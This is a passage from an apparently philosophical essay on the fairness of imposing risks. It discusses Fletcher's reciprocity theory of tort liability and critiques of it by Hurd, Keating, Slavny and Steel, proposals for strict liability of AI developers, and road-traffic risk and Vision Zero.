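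If the victim was also skiing with her eyes shut, the two risks are equal again. This would explain the traditional rule of contributory negligence, under which a careless plaintiff recovered nothing. Fletcher extends the account to assault, which he describes as a sudden increase in risk aimed at one person.

When two careful drivers collide, neither pays under either paradigm, whether because the risks were equal or because ordinary driving is useful. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, gives examples where the results differ. A railway without devices to catch sparks may be worth its cost to society and still impose a one-way risk on the land beside the track. Reciprocity requires the railway to pay for fires, but reasonableness does not. Using a phone while driving may not be worth the danger,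 but if nearly all drivers do it, the risk is reciprocal, and under that paradigm nobody owes anything. The second result is harder to accept, since people escape liability for a bad habit if enough others share it. Fletcher nevertheless accepts much the same result. He writes that negligent driving might count as reciprocal among negligent drivers, and that people who cause damage within any such community should not be liable.

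### Excuses

A nonreciprocal risk gives the victim a right to compensation, but Fletcher doesn't think the defendant must always pay. A court must also ask whether it is fair to single the defendant out. Fletcher recognizes two excuses, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance.

In a 1941 New York case, a cab driver with a gunman on his running board jumped from the moving cab near a crowd of pedestrians. He created an unreasonable danger, but the court did not think it could demand that he stay in the cab. In another case, a man heard a tugboat approaching the shore in dense fog and honked his horn to warn it off. The captain was expecting a signal to guide him into port, so he steered towards the sound and ran aground. The man could not reasonably have known that the captain was expecting a signal.

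Ignorance can also be an excuse under strict liability. Courts have let off owners of vicious dogs who had no reason to know the dogs were dangerous. In Utah, a company's blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm so badly that they killed 230 of their young. The judges dismissed the farmer's claim because nobody would have anticipated this. The judges described the issue as one of causation, but Fletcher thinks they were in effect accepting an excuse.

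If a risk is justified, the defendant had a right to run it and the victim has no claim. If the defendant merely has an excuse, the victim keeps her right but can't enforce it against him. Fletcher suggests that she, unlike a victim of ordinary background risks, might deserve priority in a public insurance scheme.

He thinks American law lost sight of this difference after *Brown v. Kendall*, an 1850 Massachusetts case. Kendall was using a stick to separate two fighting dogs and hit Brown, a bystander, in the eye. Under the older approach, Kendall would have had to show that he could not have known where Brown was standing when he raised the stick. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw instead required Brown to prove that Kendall had not taken ordinary care. Later judges applied the same test to defendants who knowingly ran risks, such as a streetcar company whose cars occasionally left the tracks. They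 also interpreted "ordinary care" as a balance of costs and benefits, so the usefulness of a risky activity became a reason not to compensate the people it injured.

The excuse of compulsion complicates Fletcher's reading of *Vincent*. The crew had no sensible alternative in the storm, much as the cab driver had none when faced with the gunman, yet the shipowner had to pay. Perhaps the cases differ because the driver was escaping with his life, whereas the crew had more than a day to think about saving a ship. That distinction seems reasonable, but it does not come from comparing the parties' risks.

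### From who pays to what is permissible

All of this concerns who pays after harm occurs. Fletcher does not conclude that people should stop imposing nonreciprocal risks. He writes that society's interests may often require an unequal distribution of risk, and he wants tort law to protect individuals by "taxing, but not prohibiting" useful activities. If the duty to pay would ruin a useful business, he would have the state subsidize the business or compensate the victims. He approves of a New York decision that treated a cement company's liability for pollution as a question of the parties' rights. But in deciding whether to also grant an injunction, the judges in that case considered the economic effects of closing the plant.

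Thirty years later, Fletcher noted in *Remembering Gary-and Tort Theory* that wrongdoing and liability do not always coincide. A defendant with an excuse has violated someone's right but need not pay, whereas the defendants in *Rylands* and *Vincent* acted properly and had to pay.

A theory of permissible risk therefore needs a further premise that connects liability with wrongdoing. The simplest is that *it is wrong to impose a risk if one would owe compensation for the harm it caused*. *Vincent* is a counterexample, because the shipowner owed compensation for the damage to the dock, but hardly anyone would say that the crew should have cast the Reynolds off into the storm. Doing so would have been foolish.

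Being able to pay compensation is neither enough to make a nonreciprocal risk permissible nor always necessary. A principle that instead made permissibility depend on being ready and able to compensate anyone harmed would allow what the crew did. But it would also allow a millionaire to play Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger after setting aside a generous sum for the stranger's family, which is wrong. And it would forbid a penniless man to take a motorboat out in rough water to save a drowning child if he might damage a dock on the way, though he seems to act rightly.

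A better premise treats the right to equal security as a prima facie right. *Imposing a nonreciprocal risk is wrong unless there is a strong enough reason for it, and the victim may be owed compensation even when there is.* This handles both examples and resembles Hansson's view that a right still creates obligations when it is overridden. But we still need to know which reasons are strong enough. The only one Fletcher discusses at any length is the activity's usefulness to the community, the test he wanted to keep out of decisions about compensation. Reciprocity would then determine who pays, but costs and benefits would still determine what people may do. Someone who wants fairness to decide both questions has to limit the reasons that count, for example by requiring, as Hansson does, that the practice benefit the person exposed.

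A lack of liability also doesn't show that imposing a risk was permissible. If two drunk drivers collide, their risks may have been equal, and on Fletcher's principle neither could recover from the other, but the police could still arrest them both.

### Which risks offset each other

Fletcher acknowledges that risks can be hard to compare. He finds it easy to say that one man's dog offsets his neighbour's cat, but harder to say whether street baseball games offset a neighbour's quail hunting, or whether everyone must engage in crop dusting for its risks to be reciprocal, or only half the community. Courts need broad categories of activity because no two people do exactly the same things. If crop dusting were always nonreciprocal towards those who don't do it, the same rule would eventually make every risk nonreciprocal. If the category is instead sports that send objects through the air,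 street baseball offsets quail hunting. Fletcher concludes that the right level of generality is a matter of judgment and that lawyers would have to rely on metaphors and images to find it.

Hurd calls his article her favourite piece of legal scholarship, but she considers its thesis "descriptively implausible, normatively unattractive, and ultimately conceptually incoherent." The charge of incoherence rests partly on this problem of categories. Suppose one neighbour keeps an ocelot, a wildcat that tends to pounce from high places, and another hangs heavy safes over the pavement. Both create "risks from above," as do golfers and people who keep pigeons. Any two risks are alike in some respects and different in others, and Hurd sees no principled way to choose which respects matter.

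A defender could compare risks by expected harm, whatever their kind. If the ocelot causes an expected loss of $400 a year and the safes $2,000, the safes pose the greater risk. But this doesn't answer another of Hurd's objections. A man with a pit bull lives next to a man whose only pets are goldfish, but who also has a tractor that can roll, a pond that can flood and a store of poison. If these add up to as much danger as the dog, the two men's risks are reciprocal, and the second man gets no compensation when the dog bites him. A court would have to examine everything dangerous about both households to settle one dog bite, whereas Fletcher wanted courts to decide without looking beyond the case at hand.

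Hurd also argues that risks are not real features of the world. If physical events are determined, a bullet that missed was never going to hit, and its "risk" only reflects someone's ignorance. She sees no moral reason to assess the risk from a viewpoint that belongs to neither party. But this objection would defeat much more than Fletcher's theory, since Hand's formula needs a probability too. Steigleder's standard of what a reasonable person would have to assume beforehand seems good enough for both.

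A further difficulty is that whether a risk counts as reciprocal depends on the choice of community. Fletcher compares keeping pets with the risks of the whole community, ordinary driving with the risks of ordinary drivers, and perhaps negligent driving with the risks of negligent drivers. The narrower the group, the more risks become reciprocal. The same difficulty affects his contrast between coal country and textile country. If a mining village has a single reservoir and the surrounding county is full of mills, a court could call the reservoir's risk reciprocal or nonreciprocal, depending on where it draws the community's boundary. Fletcher acknowledges in a footnote that his approach presupposes communities with clear membership and fairly uniform activities, which modern societies often lack. He thinks this may be one reason lawyers prefer the paradigm of reasonableness.

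### Whether unequal risk is itself a wrong

Hurd's descriptive objection starts with what the defendant gains. In *Vincent*, the shipowner benefited from the act that damaged the dock, but an airline gains nothing when its plane crashes into a house. If the airline has gained unfairly, the gain must come from enjoying an activity that endangers others more than they endanger it. By the same reasoning, the keeper of the ocelot has been gaining since he brought the animal home, and his gain ends on the day it escapes and mauls a child. He should therefore pay for the risk whether or not it causes harm, but tort law awards no damages for risk alone. Excuses would not make sense either, since someone who takes another person's umbrella by an honest mistake still has to give it back.

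Fletcher's theory can avoid much of this if we treat unequal risk as a way to decide who bears a loss rather than as a gain that someone must repay. His principle already concerns injuries, and without an injury there is no loss to allocate. Excuses also make sense on this reading, because it can be unfair to make someone bear a loss if they could not have known about the danger. But this reply weakens the connection with equal security. If a blasting company exposes two neighbours to the same risk and injures only one, both have had less than their share of security, but only one is compensated.

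Hurd objects on moral grounds that people who merely run a risk have lost nothing. If a woman walks under one of the hanging safes, never learns about it and gets home unharmed, her life has gone no worse than if she had taken another street. Hurd accepts that the safe's owner may be blameworthy, but she holds that he wrongs someone only if he harms them: "No harm, no foul." This objection matters little if Fletcher's principle only allocates losses, but it is more serious for anyone who claims that unequal risk makes an act impermissible. The best answer, as with the heavy transport on the unreinforced bridge, is probably that people have to act before they know the result, so they need some standard for the risk itself.

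### Fletcher's later view

Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, wrote that other scholars mostly cited his article as an argument for a Kantian, rights-based theory of liability. He thought its main contribution was its historical account of how reasonableness displaced reciprocity in the mid-nineteenth century as the dominant way to think about accidents, while older ideas about individual rights continued to influence decisions. He also acknowledged some difficulties with the article and mentioned replies by Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner, two leading economic theorists of law, who had questioned its coherence.

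In his 2002 essay, Fletcher writes that he had implicitly favoured reciprocity but had never believed that any synthesis could resolve the conflict between the two paradigms. Readers took reciprocity to be his answer, but he had been drawn to the conflict itself. This makes some of the objections less damaging, because a principle that competes with another doesn't have to explain every case. Simons (2024) likewise argues that a plausible theory of tort law must include a range of distinct rights, principles and values. But because Fletcher leaves the conflict unresolved, he offers no rule for cases where the paradigms lead to different results, such as when a useful factory endangers neighbours who impose no comparable risk in return.

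He continued to defend strict liability. He criticized Jules Coleman and Ernest Weinrib, two leading later tort theorists, for holding that tort liability always requires wrongdoing. He argued that neither could account for *Rylands* or *Vincent*, where the defendants had behaved reasonably and still had to pay.

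## Strict liability for nonreciprocal risks

A company that blasts rock near a village exposes the villagers to a danger they do not impose in return. Under Fletcher's principle, the company must pay for the damage even if its crew was careful. Gregory Keating, an American tort theorist, has argued since the 1990s that fairness requires such payments. His reasons help show whether the payments also make the risk itself fair.

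### Spreading the cost of accidents

In an 1897 lecture, the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes observed that tort law came from a time of isolated wrongs, such as assaults and slanders, while the courts of his day dealt mainly with injuries from railways, factories and similar businesses. A railway can predict that its trains will injure some people every year, however careful its staff are. In *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, Keating (1997) argues for enterprise liability, the rule that a business should pay for such injuries when it can spread the cost among the people who benefit from the risk.

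Suppose a firm delivers gas to 100,000 customers. About once a year, through nobody's fault, one of its tankers explodes and does $2 million of damage to a household that heats with wood. Under negligence law, the household bears the whole loss. Under enterprise liability, the firm pays and adds $20 to each customer's yearly bill. In *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents*, Keating (2000) considers it unfair to make people who take no part in an activity bear its costs while others enjoy its benefits. He thinks leaving the loss with the victim is also unfair when she is a customer, because she gets one customer's share of the benefit and nearly all of the loss.

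Economists usually defend enterprise liability as a way to prevent accidents or provide insurance cheaply, but Keating's argument doesn't depend on either. Suppose lawyers' fees and court costs add $500,000 a year, making it cheaper overall to leave the loss with the household. *Rawls in Tort Theory* (Zipursky, 2004) explains that Keating would still spread the loss because chance determines which household suffers, its loss is huge, and savings for the other customers do nothing to offset it.

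Keating also thinks the arrangement is fair to the firm, which delivers gas for its own advantage and keeps the profits when all goes well. His example is the Coast Guard, which grants shore leave partly for its own benefit and so should pay for the damage that drunk sailors predictably do. If the damage exceeds the benefit, the Coast Guard has a reason to reconsider shore leave.

Fletcher rejected loss spreading as a ground for liability because it concerns the distribution of wealth, and he thought tort liability should depend on what people have done. Keating agrees that it should, but thinks enterprise liability meets this requirement, since the gas firm owes money for explosions that its deliveries caused, regardless of its wealth.

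### Harming as a conditional wrong

In *Reasonableness and Risk*, Keating (2025) replies to critics of his 2022 book of the same name and defends his account of what someone does wrong if he causes harm without being careless. He thinks the crew in *Vincent*, the dock case, was right to keep the ship tied up, and that the shipowner would have acted wrongly only by damaging the dock and then not paying. Keating calls this a conditional wrong.

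He gives three reasons for the duty to pay. The damage resulted from the crew's own actions, it was bad for the dock owner, and without payment the shipowner would have sacrificed the dock owner's interests to his own. All three apply even if the crew should have done nothing differently.

Under this account, being willing to pay for harm doesn't excuse people from taking care. The millionaire playing Russian roulette could easily avoid the danger, so setting money aside doesn't excuse him. Strict liability adds a duty to pay for harm that occurs despite all reasonable precautions.

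But Keating counts some harm as unavoidable even when the person causing it could stop. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*, the New York pollution case that Fletcher discussed, the company had installed the most efficient equipment available, but its dust still damaged the neighbours' land. It could have prevented the damage by closing the plant, and under existing New York law the neighbours were entitled to an injunction. The court instead let the plant keep operating and awarded the neighbours money. Keating approves, because an injunction would have done more harm to the company than the dust did to the neighbours.

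Like Fletcher, Keating still needs a judgment about costs and benefits to decide whether an activity may continue. According to Zipursky, he gives people's physical security priority rather than simply adding up the costs and benefits, so a car maker would have to fit a critically important safety device even if it helped only a few people and millions had to pay for it. The duty to compensate comes after that judgment and makes a justified activity fairer to its victims, but it can't show that the activity was justified.

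### Whether the duty to pay is a price

Critics worry that a conditional wrong reduces the victim's right against being injured to a mere right to be paid afterwards. If the shipowner may damage the dock so long as he pays, he seems to be in the same position as someone who eats a restaurant meal and pays the bill.

Keating replies that a price permits people to do as much harm as they are willing to pay for, whereas strict liability presupposes that they have already taken reasonable care. In a case he discusses for another purpose, a lawyer suing Chrysler over a faulty minivan door latch alleged that senior officials had calculated that fixing it would cost more than fighting the resulting wrongful-death suits. If liability were only a price, a company that made this calculation and then paid every claim in full would have done nothing wrong. On Keating's view, the company would still have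 acted wrongly, because it could have repaired the latch.

Some of Keating's critics prefer to say that the cement company had a duty not to harm its neighbours, even if it couldn't keep that duty while running the plant. Keating finds this misleading, since the judges knew how to stop the dust and decided not to. Cappelletti takes a third view in *Justifying Harm-Based Strict Liability*. He argues that harming without repairing is a moral wrong but not a legal one, and that this kind of strict liability doesn't rest on wrongdoing. Keating defended his position on conditional wrongs again in *Seven Critics* (2026).

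I think Keating's reply successfully explains what the company must do, but it is less reassuring for the neighbours. Before *Boomer*, they could have had the plant closed or set their own terms for letting it run. Afterwards, they had to accept a sum that a court thought adequate. Their right still had a value, but the payment did not restore their power to refuse.

### Who benefits and who could have avoided the risk

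The British legal philosopher Adam Slavny also supports some strict liability, but he doesn't think reciprocity explains it. In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* (2014), he considers fairness, standing and causation as moral bases for Fletcher's principle and finds none compelling. He argues that two other considerations override nonreciprocity: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity.

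*Making Up for What?*, Fornaroli's review of Slavny's 2023 book, describes the two principles that Slavny later developed from this. Under the Benefit Principle, people bear the cost of an accident in proportion to how much they gain from the activity. Under the Avoidance Principle, whoever could have avoided the risk more cheaply bears the cost. Slavny defends both as matters of fairness.

Both can conflict with Fletcher's verdicts. An air ambulance might land on a farm to save the farmer's life and break his greenhouse, even though the pilot is careful. The farmer poses no comparable danger to aircraft, so the risk is nonreciprocal and Fletcher's principle entitles him to compensation. But it seems fairer that he should bear the loss, because the flight was for his benefit. Similarly, the blasting company might warn the villagers a week ahead, and one of them might leave his car in the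 marked zone because he can't be bothered to move it. He could have avoided the damage in a minute, while the company could have avoided it only by cancelling the work.

Slavny seems right about these cases. They damage Keating's view less than Fletcher's, because Keating already argued that the gas firm should pay on the ground that it and its customers benefit. In typical strict liability cases, the person who imposes the greater risk also gets most of the benefit and is better placed to prevent accidents. Nonreciprocity may therefore be a useful sign of who should pay without being the reason they should.

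Steel (2025) raises problems for the appeal to benefit in *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk*. If the ship had damaged the dock and then sunk anyway, its owner would have gained nothing, but surely he should still pay. Basing the duty on expected benefit would cover that case, but the payment would then no longer just cancel a gain. Steel proposes that the duty to compensate falls on the person whose interests made the harmful act permissible. A shipowner would owe compensation for damage done to save his ship, whether or not the attempt succeeded, while someone who injured one stranger to rescue another might owe none.

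Benefiting from another person's loss is also not always enough to make someone liable. A café owner who draws customers away from a worse café owes its owner nothing. And because nearly everyone imposes risks for their own benefit, the principle could extend strict liability much further than Keating wants, perhaps to ordinary driving. Steel suggests that choice matters too. If very safe AI-driven vehicles became cheap, it might be fair to make a person who still chose to drive pay for accidents even if he drove well, because he could have avoided the extra risk.

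### Abnormally dangerous activities

American law applies strict liability to blasting under the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities. In its second restatement of tort law, the American Law Institute made people who carry out such activities liable for the resulting harm even if they have "exercised the utmost care to prevent" it. Under the third restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it is not in common usage.

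The second condition, the common-usage test, follows the idea of reciprocity fairly closely. When most people in a community do something dangerous, the risk is roughly reciprocal, but when only a few do, the others bear the danger without getting much use from the permission to do it.

Keating compares how two nineteenth-century courts dealt with nonreciprocal risks. In *Rylands*, the English judges made the mill owners pay for the flood. In *Losee v. Buchanan*, an 1873 case about an exploding steam boiler, the New York court required proof of negligence. It reasoned that the victim of a careful boiler owner was compensated in another way, by his freedom to impose equal risks himself. Both solutions restore a sort of equality, but the New York one encourages everyone to become more dangerous and offers very little to people who have no use for a boiler. The common-usage test in effect applies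 the New York solution to activities most people take part in and the English one to the rest.

Once most people use AI tools, the result of the common-usage test for AI depends on how broadly the activity is described. Strict liability does not apply if the activity is *using AI*, which is in common usage, but the test favors strict liability if the activity is *training and releasing the most capable models*, which only a few companies do. Fletcher had the same difficulty in choosing how broadly to describe street baseball or crop dusting.

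The institute's commentary makes the broad description more plausible. A single company may supply all of a town's electricity or gas, but the commentary treats its wires and mains as in common usage because they reach most homes. An AI developer could argue that its models reach most homes too. Its opponents could reply that using a service doesn't make its risks reciprocal, since a customer who asks a chatbot for recipes does not endanger the developer. The commentary's comparison seems to rest on widely shared benefits, which matter more to Keating's and Slavny's theories than to Fletcher's.

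Even if a court chose the narrow description, a claimant would still have to show that training or releasing the model creates a highly significant risk that reasonable care can't remove. She might also struggle to attribute the harm to the developer. Keating notes a similar problem when a train hits a school bus, because the railway, the city's traffic planners, the school authority and the bus manufacturer may all have contributed. He thinks courts often have to ask who was at fault in such cases because they have no other way to divide responsibility. An accident involving an AI model may also have several contributors, including the developer, the business that built a product on the model, and the person who used it.

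### Strict liability for AI developers

In 2024, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. Developers would then pay for the harm their systems cause even if nobody can identify a precaution they should have taken. He would add compulsory liability insurance and, in some cases, punitive damages. Courts could adopt the main part of his proposal by extending existing doctrine, and legislatures could enact it directly. No American state had enacted it by the end of 2025.

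California did pass a narrower law in 2025. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may no longer argue in his defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. He can still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to other people's fault. The law does not introduce strict liability, and injured people still depend mainly on the ordinary tort law of their state.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts may presume the defect, the causal link, or both when the technical evidence would be excessively hard to obtain. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in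 2025.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If an AI system meets this standard and still injures a bystander, its developer may owe nothing, and the bystander bears the loss alone. Keating would want the developer and its customers to share it.

### Losses that nobody can repay

Even if developers were liable for all the harm they cause, they could pay only up to the limit of their assets, and their shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. If a company with $50 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can pay at most $50 billion, so its expected payment is only $500 million, and the people it endangers bear the other 95 per cent of the expected damage. Insurance would increase the amount available, though insurers can run out of money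 as well.

Weil designed his punitive damages for this problem. A court would award them after a smaller accident that could have been much worse. If an AI system did $10 million of damage in an incident that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion, the expected value of the larger loss would be $1 billion. The court could base an award on that figure while the developer still had money to pay. This would give developers a reason to be careful, but it would do less for fairness, because the money would go to the people injured in the small accident, and most of those exposed to the risk of the larger one would receive nothing.

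A developer's inability to pay also affects whether it may impose the risk at all. Steel argues that the dock owner in *Vincent* had to let the ship stay only because he could reasonably expect compensation. If he had known for certain that the shipowner couldn't pay, he could justifiably have turned the ship away, at least when only property was at stake. If this is right, a company can't justify a risk to strangers by its duty to compensate them if it couldn't fulfil that duty. It would need another justification for the part of the loss it couldn't cover.

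Money is also a poor remedy for some injuries, whatever the amount. Fornaroli reports Slavny's distinction between negating a harm, which makes the victim's future wellbeing what it would have been without the harm, and counterbalancing it, which gives her something of equal value instead. Rebuilding a dock comes close to negating the harm. Harms that someone can negate are easier to justify imposing. Karhu points out in *Non-Compensable Harms* that full compensation is sometimes impossible, for example when the victim is dead, and that beyond a certain point there may be little anyone can do for a person left permanently quadriplegic.

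Keating accepts that payment can't undo a death from blasting. It can still replace the income the victim's family lost and prevent the company from profiting at the victim's expense. If an AI system caused human extinction, there would be no family to support and no court to order the payment. A developer therefore can't justify any part of that risk by promising compensation.

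## Road traffic as an exchange of risks

Careful drivers expose strangers to a risk of death every day, a harm no payment can undo, yet hardly anyone objects. According to *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, people widely assume that driving is a clear example of permissible risk imposition, and philosophers have given it limited critical attention. Fairness-based theories can readily explain this assumption, since drivers endanger one another, the law lets nearly every adult drive, and almost everyone benefits from roads. If these theories can't justify careful driving, they will struggle to justify imposing most other risks.

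Fletcher stated the legal version: "If we all drive, we must suffer the costs of ordinary driving." But not everyone drives, and drivers use very different vehicles.

### Equal permission and unequal danger

Reciprocity is formal when everyone is permitted to impose a risk, whether or not they can or do, and actual when people impose comparable risks on each other. Traffic law comes close to formal reciprocity, though it bars children and people with very poor eyesight from driving. Formal reciprocity doesn't guarantee much. In *Losee*, the court denied compensation to a man whose property was damaged by a neighbor's exploding boiler, partly because he had the same right to run one.

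Whether there is actual reciprocity depends partly on who gets hurt. Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). The death rate has fallen by 21 per cent since 2011, but the number of deaths has fallen by only 9 per cent (iRAP, *WHO new data*). More than half of the dead were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, and motorcyclists alone made up nearly a third. In the WHO's 2023 breakdown, pedestrians made up 23 per cent of deaths, cyclists 6 per cent, and riders of motorcycles and other powered two- and three-wheelers 21 per cent (PAHO, *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue*).

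The WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, which have about 60 per cent of the world's vehicles. These countries therefore have nearly eight times as many deaths per vehicle as high-income countries. This inequality is terrible, but it isn't evidence of nonreciprocal risk, because a driver in Stockholm doesn't endanger anyone in Nairobi. To test reciprocity, we need to know who dies when different kinds of road user collide.

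The International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* (2025) contains such a count for 30 countries, mostly for 2023. It classifies 41,974 deaths by how the victim was travelling and what the victim collided with. The table shows the deaths on each side of five kinds of collision.

| Lighter party | Heavier party | Deaths on the lighter side | Deaths on the heavier side |
|---|---|---|---|
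| Pedestrian | Bicycle | 54 | 13 |
| Pedestrian | Car | 4,419 | 12 |
| Bicycle | Car | 1,313 | 24 |
| Motorcycle | Car | 3,283 | 111 |
| Car | Heavy goods vehicle | 1,908 | 74 |

Some countries supplied no data for some of these categories, so the small numbers are probably too low. But even if ten times as many car occupants had died in collisions with pedestrians, about 37 pedestrians would still have died for each car occupant. The figures also don't show who caused each crash or how far each group travelled. A pedestrian who runs into the road without looking may be entirely to blame for a crash. Still, a careful driver imposes a much greater risk of death on a careful pedestrian than the pedestrian imposes on the driver.

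Fletcher's description is much more accurate for people in cars. Collisions between cars killed 3,999 car occupants, and any driver could have been in either car. Another 5,618 died in crashes that involved no other vehicle or pedestrian, a risk that drivers mostly impose on themselves and their passengers. Taken strictly, however, his principle seems to require a careful driver to compensate a pedestrian he injures, because drivers impose far more risk on pedestrians than pedestrians impose on them. Fletcher avoids this result by comparing motorists with other motorists.

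A defender could reply that most drivers also walk. If someone drives to work and walks to the shops, the risks she imposes over a year may roughly match the risks she bears. This is a good reply for people like her, but not for those who are nearly always on the lighter side, who are often poor. Daniel Guillery, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, cites London data in *Why Egalitarian Philosophers (and the Rest of Us) Should Be More Concerned About Roads* (2025). People from the most deprived 30 per cent of areas face nearly twice the casualty risk of people from the least deprived 30 per cent, wherever in the city they travel.

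### Heavier cars

Two careful drivers can also impose unequal risks on each other. Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in *Pounds that Kill*, estimated how much the weight of one vehicle affects the danger to people in another. They used all 4.8 million collisions reported to the police in eight American states. Someone died in 0.19 per cent of them, according to the NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*. Holding the struck vehicle's weight constant, they found that an extra 1,000 pounds in the striking vehicle raised the probability of a death by 47 per cent. That would be an increase from 19 to about 28 fatal collisions in 10,000. The risk was higher still if the striking vehicle was a light truck.

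People who buy heavy vehicles may also drive differently, so in a simple comparison the effects of bad driving could look like effects of weight. In the version they published in 2014, Anderson and Auffhammer used three separate methods to isolate the effect of weight and found an increase of 40 to 50 per cent. This makes differences between drivers a less likely explanation for the result.

Suppose that Karin replaces her car with one that is 1,000 pounds heavier. A collision between her and Olof would now be safer for her and more dangerous for him, though both drive as before. The law still gives them the same permission to drive. Whether their risks remain reciprocal depends on how much inequality Fletcher's phrase "roughly the same degree" allows, and 47 per cent is a large difference to count as roughly equal.

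Olof can restore the balance by buying a heavier car too. But then both have paid for protection against each other, and Maja, on her bicycle, can't protect herself this way. Many people seem to have made similar choices. The average American car was about 530 pounds heavier in 2008 than twenty years earlier. A theory that requires only equal risks permits this, as long as everyone switches to a similarly heavy car.

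The government could instead charge drivers for the danger. Anderson and Auffhammer calculate that a petrol tax of $0.97 a gallon, or $136 billion a year, would equal the accident costs drivers impose on others. The tax would give Karin a reason to choose a lighter car, but the money would go to the government rather than to Olof. The government would have to spend some of it on protecting him and Maja to make the exchange fairer to them. Drivers of heavy electric cars also wouldn't pay the tax.

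People could also reduce the inequality by giving up some of their own protection. In *The Morality of Motorcycling*, Meshi Ori argues that most people should switch from cars to motorcycles as their main transport, which Hansson disputes in a reply. A motorcyclist does much less damage to people in cars than they do to him, so the switch would bring the risks that former drivers impose closer to the risks they bear. But much of the change would come from putting the new riders in greater danger, and they would still endanger pedestrians. Collisions with motorcycles killed 971 pedestrians in the countries that the International Transport Forum studied. If fairness required only equal exposure, making drivers less safe would count as an improvement even if it helped nobody else. Theories that also require the practice to benefit those exposed can reject such a change.

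### People who never drive

Maja never drives, but the usual argument for exposing her to traffic is that she benefits from other people's driving. Vans deliver her food, buses take her to work, friends give her lifts, and an ambulance will come if she has a heart attack. The WHO points out that a few minutes' delay in treatment after a road crash can determine whether someone survives, so roads that let ambulances move quickly are a substantial benefit.

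These benefits don't obviously justify Karin's drive to the cinema. The ambulance would come just as quickly, perhaps more quickly, if Karin stayed at home. A defender can point out that ambulances and private cars share the same roads, and that nobody would want the police to ask each driver where she was going and why. These are good reasons for the law to permit pleasure trips, but they don't show that Maja has received anything in return for the risk. To defend Karin's trip, one has to appeal to the wider system of exchanges in Hansson's condition.

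Maja may have a more troublesome reply. She can accept that she is better off with motor traffic than without it, but still ask why it has to be arranged this way. A town could keep its ambulances, buses and delivery vans while lowering speeds, building cycle paths and adding safe crossings. She would then keep most of the benefits at much less risk.

The figures on speed make this reply persuasive. A pedestrian hit by the front of a car is 4.5 times as likely to die at 65 km/h as at 50 km/h, according to the WHO. Over ten kilometres of clear road, the faster driver saves less than three minutes. The WHO also estimates that each 1 per cent increase in average speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by 4 per cent. If the same ratio holds when speed falls, driving 5 per cent more slowly would cut that risk by nearly a fifth and add about 40 seconds to a 12-minute journey. Few drivers could reasonably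 claim that those 40 seconds matter more than the reduction in risk to Maja and to themselves.

Other changes place a greater burden on people. Slower vans make deliveries more expensive, and speed bumps delay all traffic, including ambulances. Maja can't demand every possible reduction in risk regardless of how it affects other people, some of whom are no better off than she is. As with the filters on the chemical plants, her strongest claim is to changes that protect her a great deal and burden others little. This claim, like the complaint about fast driving, depends on the choice of baseline.

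Guillery has a good reply to the objection that Maja accepts the risk by going out on the road. People depend on roads to move around and meet each other at all, because most useful land is fenced off or built on, and much of it is privately owned. Because property rules force Maja onto the road, he argues, they are harder to justify if the road is dangerous for her or mainly serves people who can afford a car. He also thinks it would be unjust for a small, unaccountable group of road users to make the rules for everyone.

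### Vision Zero

Vision Zero, a road safety policy that began in Sweden in 1997, is based on the idea that governments should build a system in which nobody is killed or seriously injured. Edinburgh Napier University's *Ethics and road safety* (2019) describes its ethical stance as a refusal to tolerate such losses any longer, and adds that different actors must share the responsibility for preventing them. Norway later based its road safety policy on Vision Zero. Elvebakk (2005) observed in *Ethics and transport safety policy* that supporters of Vision Zero explicitly presented it as more ethically justifiable than other approaches, or even as the only justifiable one.

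If a driver looks away for a second and hits a child at a crossing, the traditional response is to blame the driver. Under the "safe system" approach, which applies the same idea, planners assume that some drivers will look away. They might lower the speed limit near the crossing, narrow the road or build a bridge, so that the mistake doesn't cause a crash, or the child survives if it does. The driver still has to take care, but the child's life depends less on it. In July 2026, United Nations member states adopted a declaration that commits them to this approach.

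Vision Zero doesn't require equal risks. A road where cyclists faced three times the risk of drivers would nearly meet its standard if both risks were tiny. In practice, though, it gives more protection to people who are poorly protected by reciprocity. Planners who want everyone to survive a crash at a crossing have to set the speed by what a pedestrian's body can withstand, which is much less than people in cars can withstand.

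Taken literally, the refusal to accept any death leads back to the paralysis problem. No town could open a road until it had eliminated every chance of a fatal crash, and ambulances couldn't use the road either. It is more sensible to treat zero deaths as an aim that obliges governments to keep looking for improvements. But then Karin can't use Vision Zero to decide whether she may drive tomorrow, while people are still dying on the roads. She needs a principle like Hansson's for that. Hansson has also worked on Vision Zero, and edited *The Vision Zero Handbook* with Edvardsson Björnberg and Belin. The book also applies the idea to workplaces, fires and suicide prevention.

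Sweden had 20 road deaths per million people in 2025, the lowest rate in the European Union, according to The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths drop slightly in 2025*. The world average was roughly 140. It is hard to tell how much Vision Zero contributed to Sweden's low rate, because Sweden is rich and roads have become safer in many places. A study in *Lancet Public Health*, reported by Fortune (2026), found that the global rate of road deaths fell by more than 30 per cent between 1990 and 2023.

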